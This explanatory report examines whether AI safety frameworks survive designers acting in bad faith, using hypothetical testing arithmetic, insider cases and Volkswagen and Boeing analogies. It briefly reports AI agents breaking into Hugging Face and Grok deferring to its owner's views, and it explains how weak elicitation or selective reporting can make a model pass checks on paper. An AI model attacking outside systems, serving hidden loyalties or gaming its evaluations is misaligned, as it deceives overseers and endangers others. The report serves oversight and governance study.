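# Can AI safety protocols be reliable when their designers do not act in good faith?

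## What is a safety protocol, and where does it depend on good faith?

In AI development, a safety protocol is a set procedure for finding and limiting the dangers of an AI system. It consists of tests, thresholds that separate tolerable results from alarming ones, safeguards, and rules for deciding whether to release the system. Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, publish their protocols for severe risks in documents called safety frameworks. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has its Preparedness Framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, the research non-profit that introduced the idea of safety frameworks, counts twelve companies that had one by December 2025.

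The company that writes a framework usually also runs the tests, interprets the results, grants the exceptions and amends the text. Laws have begun to limit this discretion, but only modestly. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework describing its approach to thresholds, safeguards and outside assessment, but the developer still chooses most of the contents. The influence has mostly run from companies to legislatures. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the company frameworks served as a foundation for the California law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

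All of this works tolerably well if the people doing the work want it to succeed. When they want something else, such as profit, a foreign government's favour or power for themselves, how much of it still works depends on exactly where the procedure leaves room for choice.

### What a framework contains

METR found nine recurring elements in the twelve documents.

| Element | What the company undertakes | Frameworks with it (of 12) |
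|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Name the abilities that would make a model severely dangerous | 9 |
| Model weight security | Protect the trained model from theft | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Stop users from drawing on dangerous abilities | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | Hold a model back if safeguards are not ready | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | Stop training in the same event | 8 |
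| Capability elicitation | Test for the most the model can do | 7 |
| Evaluation timing | Test at stated moments or intervals | 9 |
| Accountability | Say who oversees the process | 12 |
| Updates | Say that the text will change, and sometimes how | 12 |

Every company keeps the right to change its framework, and only eight say anything about when they would stop developing a model. Even that count is generous, because it includes NVIDIA for a phrase about having mechanisms to pause development "when necessary". The survey shows that an element is present but doesn't establish that it binds anyone.

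The elements are supposed to work together as a series of if-then rules. The company imagines how a model could cause a catastrophe, works out what ability the model would need, and tests for it. If the test is positive, the company applies stronger safeguards, or waits until it can.

### One model's passage through a framework

In a hypothetical example, a company has trained a model called Alder-3 and governs it by rules much like those in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

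Developers first exercise discretion when they choose which risks to track, before any testing. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what the tools of about 2021 allowed, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Three areas qualified in 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Suppose Alder-3's makers notice that it is very good at changing people's political opinions. The framework would not require them to measure this ability. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in the 2025 version, saying that persuasion did not fit the criteria and that the company would address the problem through usage rules and investigations of misuse. However, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance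 Framework*, a separate document that OpenAI describes as focused on specific regulatory obligations, includes harmful manipulation among its risk tiers.

Biology is on the list, so Alder-3's team has to decide how to tell whether the model has reached the threshold. OpenAI defines the "High" level as "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to make a known biological or chemical weapon. To turn "meaningful" into a score, the team writes its own set of laboratory troubleshooting questions and chooses 50% correct as the score that will count as a warning. Outsiders can check a published number more easily than an adjective, but the number need not be strict. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, required its model's dishonesty rate on a benchmark called MASK to stay below 50%, so a model that lied 49% of the time would pass.

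Then the testers have to draw the ability out, which the field calls elicitation, and the score depends heavily on how much effort they make. Suppose Alder-3 has a 15% chance of answering any given question correctly on one try. One try per question gives a score of about 15%, far below the warning line. But a patient attacker would try many times, and the chance of at least one correct answer in *N* independent tries is 1 − (1 − 0.15)^*N*, which is about 80% for ten tries. If the attacker can recognise the right answer, the same model is well over the line, even though nobody faked the lower score. OpenAI undertakes to approximate the full capability that its imagined adversary could extract, using a version of the model that hardly ever refuses and the best supporting software available. The company decides how many weeks of skilled work to devote to this.

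Suppose the testers do it properly and Alder-3 scores 53%. That score is still only indicative, because the determination also "reflects holistic judgment" about all the evidence, including how sound the test was. The reviewers might decide that the questions had leaked into the training data, or that textbook questions are weak evidence about real laboratory work, and order a deeper study. They might be right to do so. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies even more on judgment. The company says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, so it asks for a strong argument that the model is safe. It concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. OpenAI has been moving the same way. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) called for structured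 safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, with the full "safety case" of aviation and nuclear power as a distant ideal. An argument can take in evidence that a fixed score would miss, but it also depends more on the honesty of whoever judges it.

If the reviewers find that Alder-3 has crossed the threshold, they ask whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. However, OpenAI allows itself to lower its requirements when a rival has released an equally dangerous model with weaker protection. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. Outsiders can verify the announcement, but the company itself makes the judgement about overall risk.

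OpenAI's reviewers, the Safety Advisory Group, can only make recommendations. The chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The leadership also appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms and can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster" under the framework. The board may reverse a decision, and its safety committee can demand reports. According to OpenAI's more recent *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. That "may" could be loose drafting in a blog post, or it could mean that review is optional. At Naver, the South Korean internet company, the board or its risk committee makes the final decision, while Cohere's chief executive delegates it to the chief scientist.

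Finally, OpenAI can change the framework itself. Its advisory group reviews proposed amendments and its leadership decides on them, as with a model release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework after concluding that its coming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, the highest. The timing looks less self-serving given that OpenAI had said in the 2025 text that it expected to update the framework before any model got that far. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had also paused training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI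 declared the threshold met, which shows that a company can also use its discretion cautiously.

### Good faith, bad faith and their neighbours

In this report, a designer is anyone who can write, run, interpret, waive or change a safety protocol, from the engineer who picks the number of tries to the chief executive who signs off. Designers act in good faith when they pursue the protocol's stated aim and are honest about what they are doing. They act in bad faith when they pursue another aim while pretending to pursue the stated one.

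Bad faith requires pretence by definition. An executive who openly drops a safeguard because it costs too much may be reckless, but is not acting in bad faith. An engineer who secretly softens a test is acting in bad faith, even if she sincerely thinks the threshold is foolish and means well.

Error is not bad faith, and neither is negligence, which is a failure to take the care the job requires. Self-deception is harder to classify. A manager with a launch date to meet may sincerely believe every argument that the test was flawed and consider every argument that it was sound pedantic, deceiving nobody but himself. Open disagreement is, in principle, the easiest to distinguish from bad faith. When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked risks, it said so in the change log and gave reasons. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) made the change headline news, and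 *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, objected that a company should track such risks long before they become problems. One can agree with the essay about the need for early measurement without thinking OpenAI dishonest.

Outsiders can seldom tell these apart, because the same visible conduct fits several of them. For example, Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses from the first year under its policy in its public log of changes. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, including best-of-*N*, which means taking the best of several tries, as in the Alder-3 arithmetic. The company said that the extra days had improved the tests and that the risk was minimal, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Anthropic was probably acting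 in good faith, since three days is trivial and it volunteered the information. But a company that disliked its own deadlines and wanted looser ones would have published much the same paragraph. The two companies would differ in what their staff said to one another beforehand, which outsiders do not see.

Checks are better when they do not require anyone to judge motives, but motives still matter because dishonest people, unlike mistakes, adapt to the check. A checklist will help a tester who forgets to run ten tries, but it will not stop one who runs a single try and ticks the box anyway. A protocol can therefore have an excellent record of catching errors and still offer no protection against deliberate cheating, and years of good results from honest staff would not reveal this weakness.

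### Who is dishonest matters

An insider is a person with authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or decisions. Insider risk is the chance that such a person causes harm through that access, on purpose or not. Most designers are insiders, but many insiders, such as data centre technicians, design nothing and could still steal or alter a model. The remedy depends on how many insiders are dishonest and how senior they are.

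A single dishonest tester at Alder-3's company might want the model released and report the one-try score as if it were the best she could get. The company can deal with her, at least in principle, by having a colleague repeat the test and by keeping logs she cannot edit.

Now suppose the colleague and their manager are both in on it, because the whole team's bonuses depend on the launch. A second signature from inside the group then adds no protection. The company needs a reviewer with no stake in the launch, or a member of the group who is willing to talk, and it needs to look for both before it has any reason for suspicion.

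Dishonest leaders pose a different problem because they do not have to falsify anything. They can appoint agreeable reviewers, accept the remaining risk, or amend the protocol. The people who run every internal safeguard against a rogue tester ultimately report to them. Any remedy has to come from people or mechanisms outside their control: a board with its own sources of information, a court, an outside auditor, or evidence that can be checked without taking anyone's word for it.

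The published frameworks deal with these cases unevenly. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Previously, the company had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders controlled by a state. By July 2026 Anthropic was recommending that, once AI can largely automate AI research, developers restrict and monitor their own people "up to and including the company's CEO". However, this is a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. In its own plan, the company promises to keep comprehensive logs of critical development work and use AI to analyse them for worrying behaviour by insiders. This should help against the tester, but it helps against the leadership only if someone outside the leadership can read the logs.

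### Three questions for any check

Anyone evaluating a proposed check on bad faith can ask what it establishes, whom we still have to trust, and what happens if that party is also dishonest.

Microsoft's framework, as METR quotes it, is a convenient test case because it is one of the few places where a company addresses good faith by name. Before Microsoft releases a risky model, executive officers or their delegates must assess whether staff prepared the recommendation in "a good faith attempt" to determine the model's capabilities and reduce its risks. This establishes that a senior person has considered whether the staff were honest, but we still have to trust that person and the documents they review, which the staff wrote. An alert executive might notice a dishonest tester, but if the executive is dishonest, the clause achieves nothing, leaving only the other protections Microsoft mentions: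 internal audit, board oversight, and a channel through which employees can report concerns anonymously. The same three questions apply to each of these.

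## What motives have led insiders to act against a protocol's purpose?

The public record of AI insiders who misused their position is short, and little of it concerns safety protocols directly. It includes deleted training data, a hidden microphone, political instructions given to a chatbot, and a quarrel over how closely to watch a test. The cases matter for safety because the people involved had access to models, data or decisions, and someone with the same motive could target a safeguard instead. The strength of the evidence varies a lot. One case ended in a criminal conviction, another ended in a civil judgment, and a third is awaiting trial. The rest depend on leaked messages or on a company's own explanation.

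### Commercial pressure

Nearly everyone at a company that sells AI models gains from releasing them on time, including engineers who hold its shares, so ordinary employees can have this motive. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times report from September 2026, describes how this motive may have affected testing at OpenAI. Months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on schedule. According to the employees, no extra security measures followed.

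OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the company took all such concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting them, and recognised "a need to move faster" on security. He said it had slowed some development and was strengthening security in research and testing. His quoted comments neither confirm nor dispute the exchange of emails. The exchange is fairly well established because the reporters saw the messages themselves, but the claim that nothing came of it depends on anonymous employees. The New York Times disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

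This does not by itself amount to bad faith, because bad faith requires pretence and the executives seem to have given their real reason. They may have thought the monitoring adequate and the employees overcautious, or they may have known that it was poor and openly accepted the risk. It would be bad faith if they had privately agreed with the employees while assuring the Safety Advisory Group or the public that the monitoring was fine, but the report contains no evidence on that point. It also doesn't establish that better monitoring would have stopped the attack. Hindsight is a problem too, since a large company receives many warnings and newspapers quote the ones that preceded a disaster.

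The report's other material fits defensiveness at least as well as deceit. When the security firm Hacktron demonstrated a way into OpenAI's systems in July, Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. The day before the report appeared, OpenAI said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns its own researchers had raised. A company that cared only about releasing products would not have done that, but the decision came after two months of public embarrassment, so it is weak evidence of how the same executives weigh a warning when nobody outside is watching.

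### Grievance and private gain

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, dismissed an intern called Tian Keyu in August 2024. According to SHINE's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*, an internal company memo alleged that Tian, dissatisfied with how the company allocated resources, had deliberately altered code in June and July and badly disrupted model training for a research project. ByteDance sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and demanded a public apology.

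Rumours inflated the affair to one involving more than 8,000 graphics processors and losses in the millions of dollars. NDTV's *TikTok Maker Bytedance Sues Intern For AI Breach, Seeks 9 Crore* reported that ByteDance called these claims "seriously exaggerated". The company said the damage was confined to one project in its commercial technology team.

In an October 2026 interview with Bloomberg, Tian said that he had shut down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers, according to a Chinese summary, IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*. He accepted that this was wrong, but he also called it a "vigilante act" and said that he had been giving someone a taste of their own medicine, according to 凤凰网's *字节跳动前实习生田柯宇获近3000万美元融资，创办世界模型公司叫板李飞飞* (2026). A court found that he had breached his contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan, a sixteenth of what ByteDance had asked for. He also lost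 all his wages.

A breach of contract is consistent with either account. Tampering with code over two months is a much more serious offence than stopping one colleague's program, and it would have needed far more concealment. Both accounts involve resentment about who got the computing power. Tian seems to have believed he was correcting an injustice, which is probably common among people who act on a grievance and makes them hard to spot in advance. His professional record would have given little warning either. 聯合新聞網's *因「嚴重違規」遭解僱…字節跳動前實習生設實驗室 獲注資3000萬美元* reports that a paper he wrote with the same ByteDance team won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2024. Investors have since put nearly $30 million into his start-up.

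星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) describes a case in which a Beijing court established a plainer motive. An engineer surnamed Wang worked in a technology company's department for AI-generated short dramas. In the summer of 2024 the department told its staff three times to move their data to new servers, after which they would lose the right to use the old ones. On 3 September Wang logged in to the old servers with his old account, which still worked. He couldn't find his own department's folder, so he tried to list the AI games department's files. When the system was slow to respond, he used administrator rights to delete everything in the directory, and went home.

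Maintenance staff noticed 17 hours later. By then the company had lost 89 terabytes of data, including years of training material and its own models for generating 3D images.

Wang said he had thought nobody needed the files any more. Prosecutors then found messages in which he had agreed to run an acquaintance's models on the company's hardware, and concluded that he had been making room for them. More than a month after the deletion, he told the acquaintance he would dare to do it again. Without those messages, his excuse would have been hard to refute, because careless employees do delete files they believe are useless. In March 2026 the court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and his appeal failed.

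### Espionage

The best-known recent case may not involve espionage. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) reports that an OpenAI security team swept an executive conference room on 30 September 2026 and found a recorder hidden by toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined the company in July 2025, and OpenAI fired him. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty.

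Prosecutors have a good deal of evidence about the recording. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* quotes a 23 November filing that says Alfozan's personal computer held hundreds of audio files, dozens of them from meetings or conversations at OpenAI in September. He had allegedly sorted them by date, renamed them by content and uploaded at least some to Dropbox, and his phone held a photograph of a confidential term sheet for a partnership with another company.

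The evidence of a Saudi connection is more circumstantial. Prosecutors say at least one recording captured a meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays the Financial Times. They also say Alfozan repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI software tool, about the company's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* describes messages in which a member of the Saudi royal family urged him to join an AI initiative in the kingdom. Alfozan agreed but said he wouldn't leave until his OpenAI shares had vested. The FBI arrested him three days before he was due to take a one-way flight to Riyadh.

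His lawyers say that he has no covert ties to the Saudi government and gave investigators access to his phone. They describe him as an over-curious tinkerer with no worse intentions. According to Metz and Mekelburg, in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*, they also say that he was about to begin parental leave, that his wife's permission to work in the United States was ending, and that the suspicious electronics in his home monitored heating, water use and the cat's litter box. These explanations make the flight look less like an escape, but they don't account for the recordings.

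The question of motive was still open in the week that prosecutors unsealed the complaint, when Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, cited the case as a reason for winning "the global super intelligence race", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026). In November, prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. On 24 November Judge Alex Tse, who had refused bail in October, ordered his release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said. But at the same hearing a prosecutor said that investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. The trial is due to begin on 20 January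 2027, although the defence plans to ask for a delay.

Recordings from a bugged meeting room would not by themselves show why a person made them. He might have done it for a foreign state, to impress a future employer, to get ahead in his present job, or out of curiosity. The charge against the OpenAI engineer also does not concern a safety protocol. The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says* quotes a statement from OpenAI that it had no indication of improper access to model weights or source code.

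### Political views and loyalty to an owner

The clearest examples of insiders changing a model's political behaviour without permission, if xAI's account is true, involve Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The changes were to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question. In February 2025, users discovered that the prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone, believing it would help, and that the company had removed it. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture.

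On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X, Musk's social network. xAI said that someone had circumvented its review process at about 3:15 that morning and made an unauthorised change to the prompt, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

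xAI's statement about May named nobody and gave no motive. Musk had himself complained publicly about the treatment of white South Africans, so an employee might have been trying to please him or might simply have shared his opinion. But someone who wanted to embarrass Musk could have done the same thing, and so could someone acting on instructions from above. The choice between these explanations matters for the remedy. Compulsory review stops an employee who acts alone. It doesn't stop an owner, who can have the change authorised. Publishing the prompt is more useful here because outsiders can object to an authorised instruction too, provided that the published text is the one actually in use.

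In July 2025, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, asked the newly released Grok 4 for a one-word answer on whether it supported Israel or the Palestinians. Its visible reasoning included a search for Musk's posts on the subject, after which it answered "Israel". Willison found no instruction in the system prompt to consult Musk's views. His best guess was that the model had connected the facts that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI. A few days later, xAI similarly explained that when users asked Grok for its opinion, it reasoned that an AI has none and looked for what the company or Musk had said. xAI changed the prompt to tell the model to rely on its own analysis.

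If that is right, Grok deferred to its owner even though no designer had meant it to. A model's favouring its owner is therefore weak evidence that an employee was disloyal or overly loyal. But a company that had wanted the deference could have given the same explanation. Willison also noticed the deference only because Grok displayed its search. A model that had learned Musk's opinions during training would not have needed to look them up. This is part of why researchers worry about secret loyalties, which are a model's undisclosed dispositions to serve a particular person or group.

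### Beliefs about AI itself

Some people in the field think that AI should eventually succeed humanity, a view often called successionism. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a Turing Award winner, argued in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession* that the transition was inevitable and that people should prepare for it instead of resisting. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that humanity has no unified authority that could decide to stop, that researchers will work out how intelligence functions and won't halt at the human level, and that the most intelligent agents will tend to gain resources and power over time. He thought people could choose to regard such successors as their offspring and be proud of them. Guillaume Verdon, a founder of the "effective accelerationism" movement, has written that the movement has no particular allegiance to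 biological life.

An engineer who took this view seriously could see a protocol for controlling AI as an obstacle to something good. To sabotage it, the engineer would also need access to the protocol, would have to conclude that this model is worth acting for at this moment, and would have to be willing to deceive colleagues. An engineer could also accept Sutton's prediction but want the handover to go slowly and carefully, and so welcome good safety testing. No public evidence connects either man with interference in anyone's safety procedures, and both have stated their views openly on stage.

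It is unclear how many developers agree with them. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, half of the respondents put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5% or more. The answers don't show who would welcome that outcome, because the question was only about its likelihood. A company that questioned its staff about this would mostly identify the candid ones and teach the others to hide their views.

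The opposite accusation is that people who work on safety put their ideology above their duties to the company. After OpenAI's board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, the investor Vinod Khosla blamed the directors' belief in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and takes AI risk seriously. Helen Toner, one of those directors, said the board removed Altman because he had not been honest with it. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, alleged a commercial motive instead, accusing Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulation that would favour it. Anthropic denied this. Neither Khosla nor Sacks presented evidence that anyone had falsified a safety result.

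A tester at Alder-3's company who is convinced that the model must never be released could mark doubtful answers as correct until the score passes the warning line, then report the result as an ordinary measurement. She would be acting in bad faith just as much as a colleague who marked them as wrong to save the launch. Arguing for a stricter threshold at a meeting, refusing to sign off, or resigning in protest would not be bad faith, however inconvenient her employer found it. A dismissal doesn't establish which kind of conduct took place. OpenAI said it fired three researchers in October 2026 for mishandling sensitive information, while they argued that their abrupt removal could deter colleagues from raising safety concerns.

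### What the known cases can support

These people became publicly known because something exposed them. Wang stopped a whole department's work, users could read Grok's replies, a security team happened to sweep the right room, and OpenAI's employees talked to reporters. A tester who quietly tried less hard to draw out a model's abilities would cause no incident, only a slightly lower score. Companies also have good reasons to deal with such people privately, so even the cases they detect may never become public.

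This bias can distort the apparent mix of motives as well as their number. Suppose ten resentful saboteurs and ten patient infiltrators are at work, and companies catch nine of the saboteurs, because the damage is obvious, but only one of the infiltrators. Grievance will then look nine times as common as infiltration, although the two are equally common. The real detection rates are unknown. Nobody can calculate a base rate from these cases, because the number of insiders who had the opportunity and behaved well is also unknown. Some accusations may also prove false or inflated, which could make misconduct look more common than it is.

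The cases show that fairly junior people can do serious damage. Wang was an ordinary engineer with a password that should have stopped working. Even by his own account, Tian, an intern, could end a colleague's training run. Their motives came out only afterwards, through private messages and an interview. A company would therefore do better to restrict what people can do alone than to guess which of them is resentful, greedy or ideologically committed. A rule requiring a second person's approval before anyone deletes another team's data would have stopped Wang, whatever he wanted the space for. It would not have affected the two OpenAI employees' emails, because those went to the people who give such approvals.

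## How can a protocol be followed on paper and defeated in practice?

People who design a safety protocol can often defeat it without doing anything unauthorised. They carry out every step the document requires and find nothing alarming. The engineer who wiped 89 terabytes of his company's data, by contrast, did something nobody had authorised, and a court could convict him for it.

### Complying in name only

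The makers of Alder-3, the hypothetical model with a warning line of 50% on a biology test, could defeat their protocol in several ways while following it on paper. They could write the framework to require tests only before public release, then use the untested model inside the company for as long as they like. They could define the threshold as "meaningful" help to a novice, then never judge any help to be meaningful. They could also allow only one try per question on the test, when an attacker would make ten.

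Selective reporting is harder to spot. Suppose the team tests thoroughly, and Alder-3 would get 53% of such questions right in the long run. On a test of 100 fresh questions, it would still score below 50% by luck about 24% of the time. If the team runs five of these tests and publishes only the lowest score, it has about a 75% chance of publishing a genuine score below 50%. Readers could guard against this if developers always reported how often they had run a test and how much the results varied, but reporting in the field is poor. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 articles about benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to compare models. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

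The makers could also pick a measure that rises whenever the model gets cleverer, and announce each rise as progress on safety.

Honest people also do versions of all these things, and their paperwork looks much the same. Two cases from older industries show more clearly what can happen behind such paperwork, because courts and official inquiries later obtained the internal records.

### Volkswagen

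Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, and the United States limits how much of these gases cars sold there can emit. The official test takes place in a laboratory, where the car's wheels turn on rollers while the driver follows a fixed sequence of speeds that every manufacturer knows in advance.

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, commissioned a team at West Virginia University to measure emissions from European diesel cars on American roads. The team proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, according to a presentation by one of its members (Thiruvengadam, 2019). Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* identifies the three cars tested as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. The team fitted them with portable instruments and drove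 them in California on motorways, in cities and up and down hills.

*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported that, of three cars tested, one emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirmed that both were Volkswagens. The third car stayed at or below the limit except on hilly rural roads, where it emitted about ten times the permitted amount.

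The same two Volkswagens also went through the official cycle at a laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's regulator. They emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre there, roughly half and a third of the limit.

The team had ruled out some innocent explanations. None of the cars showed a fault code. The road tests began with warm engines, which should have made the results cleaner than the laboratory's, because a cold engine pollutes more. On a drive of nearly 4,000 kilometres, one Volkswagen averaged six times the limit but fell below it on flat stretches at a steady speed, so its equipment evidently worked. Still, Thompson and colleagues accused no one. They called the cars Vehicles A, B and C and limited their conclusions to those three.

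CARB and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took over the investigation. Volkswagen at first denied using any cheating software and offered technical explanations and a recall, which did little to reduce emissions on the road. The regulators then made clear they would not approve the next year's diesels without a proper explanation. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* records that the company admitted in September 2015 that the cars contained "defeat devices". The software used steering wheel position, speed, running time and air pressure to detect when the car was undergoing the official test, and ran the full emissions controls only then.

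EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that about 590,000 cars in the United States were involved, with emissions of up to 40 times the standard. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Volkswagen* dates the scheme from about May 2006 to November 2015. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies and paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. According to the Department of Justice, one of the felonies was obstruction of justice, for destroying documents about the scheme.

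Nobody had to forge a measurement in the Volkswagen case. California's laboratory measured the exhaust correctly, but the car polluted more on the road. Regulators' routine checks had not caught this in the preceding years. A week after the scandal broke, EPA added screening for defeat devices to its oversight. The screening helps as long as manufacturers can't predict the new tests as easily as the old one.

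Volkswagen's software was illegal, but carmakers had legal ways to get a similar effect. ICCT (2015) distinguished the fraud from the loopholes that let manufacturers follow the letter of the rules while disregarding their purpose. In its view, the fraud drew attention to a wider problem, since official results had been improving for years without a matching fall in real emissions.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

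Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a false sensor reading caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to raise it. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS acted on only one at a time.

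The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft. The agency doesn't have enough engineers to examine every part of a new airliner, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees, known as authorised representatives, approve much of the work on its behalf. Boeing paid them, but they were supposed to look after the FAA's interests.

The most critical of the inquiries was a September 2020 report by the Democratic staff of the US House transportation committee. It cited minutes of a 2013 meeting at which Boeing employees worried that describing MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and pilot training. They preferred to present it as an addition to an existing system. More training could cost Boeing money, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed time in a simulator.

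The committee also found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Some of the authorised representatives knew about the simulator result, but the FAA did not hear of it. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they perceived undue pressure.

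A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities had reached the same conclusion in less accusatory terms in October 2019. During development, Boeing had made MCAS considerably more powerful and extended it to low speeds. The FAA received information about MCAS in fragments spread across separate groups, so few people there could see what the whole system did. The panel thought the FAA's technical staff would probably have demanded a special review if they had known the details.

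In April 2019 Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said that the company had followed its normal design and certification process, but in October he told Congress that it had made mistakes. In a $2.5 billion settlement with prosecutors in January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides on pilot training. According to the settlement, the misconduct was not pervasive and senior management had not facilitated it. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. In November 2025 a judge dismissed the charge against the company at the government's request.

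The extent of bad faith is still disputed. If Boeing's admission is accurate, two people concealed something they knew mattered. Much of the rest looks more like optimism under commercial pressure, which may have seemed reasonable to the people involved.

The investigators mostly agreed that the rules had been followed. A committee of experts appointed by the transport secretary reported in January 2020 that the FAA had followed its established process, and it defended delegation as a sound way to use scarce expertise. The House committee saw the two crashes of a compliant aircraft as evidence that the process itself was broken. These views are partly compatible. Delegation can work well for ordinary engineering, where the manufacturer's staff know most and have little reason to hide it, and still fail on the one feature that the manufacturer would prefer the regulator not to examine.

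### Scores that rise without safety improving

An AI company may be able to make its safety results look good just by training a larger model, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write special software to improve theirs. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how many safety benchmarks improve simply because models become more capable. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting such gains in capability as gains in safety.

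Ren and colleagues gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, a weighted average of its results on twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The weights came from principal component analysis, which gives more weight to the tests that best separate the models. The score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer, and compared the rankings. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other.

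| Benchmark | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts; used in research on supervising stronger AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
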